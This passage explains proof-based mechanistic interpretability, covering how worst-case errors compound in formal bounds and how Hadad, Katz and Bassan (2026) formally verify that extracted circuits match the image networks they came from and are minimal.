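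Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors and consider their compounding a key obstacle. When they bounded certain matrices only by their largest singular values, a measure of overall size, one strategy's guaranteed accuracy fell from 63% to 0.0003%. These networks have one layer, and each layer of a deeper network would add its own worst-case error. The same effect makes the method useful for judging explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more faithful account of a network gives tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

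In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that circuits in learned image models match the networks they came from. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A standard verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every image in a small region around given examples. In a second check, the components outside the circuit can take any values they reach on such images, and the circuit must still give nearly the same output. This second check is much stronger than InterpBench's, which swapped in values from a sample of inputs.

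They also prove that circuits are small in various senses. Showing that each component is necessary on its own doesn't rule out a smaller circuit. Suppose a circuit combines $x_2$, $x_1$ and a second copy of $x_1$ with "exclusive or". The copies cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct.

These proofs are not modular, because the verifier has to handle the network and its circuit together, which makes the problem larger instead of splitting it up. But unlike circuits found by sampling, a certified circuit could give a later modular proof a boundary that holds for every input in a region.
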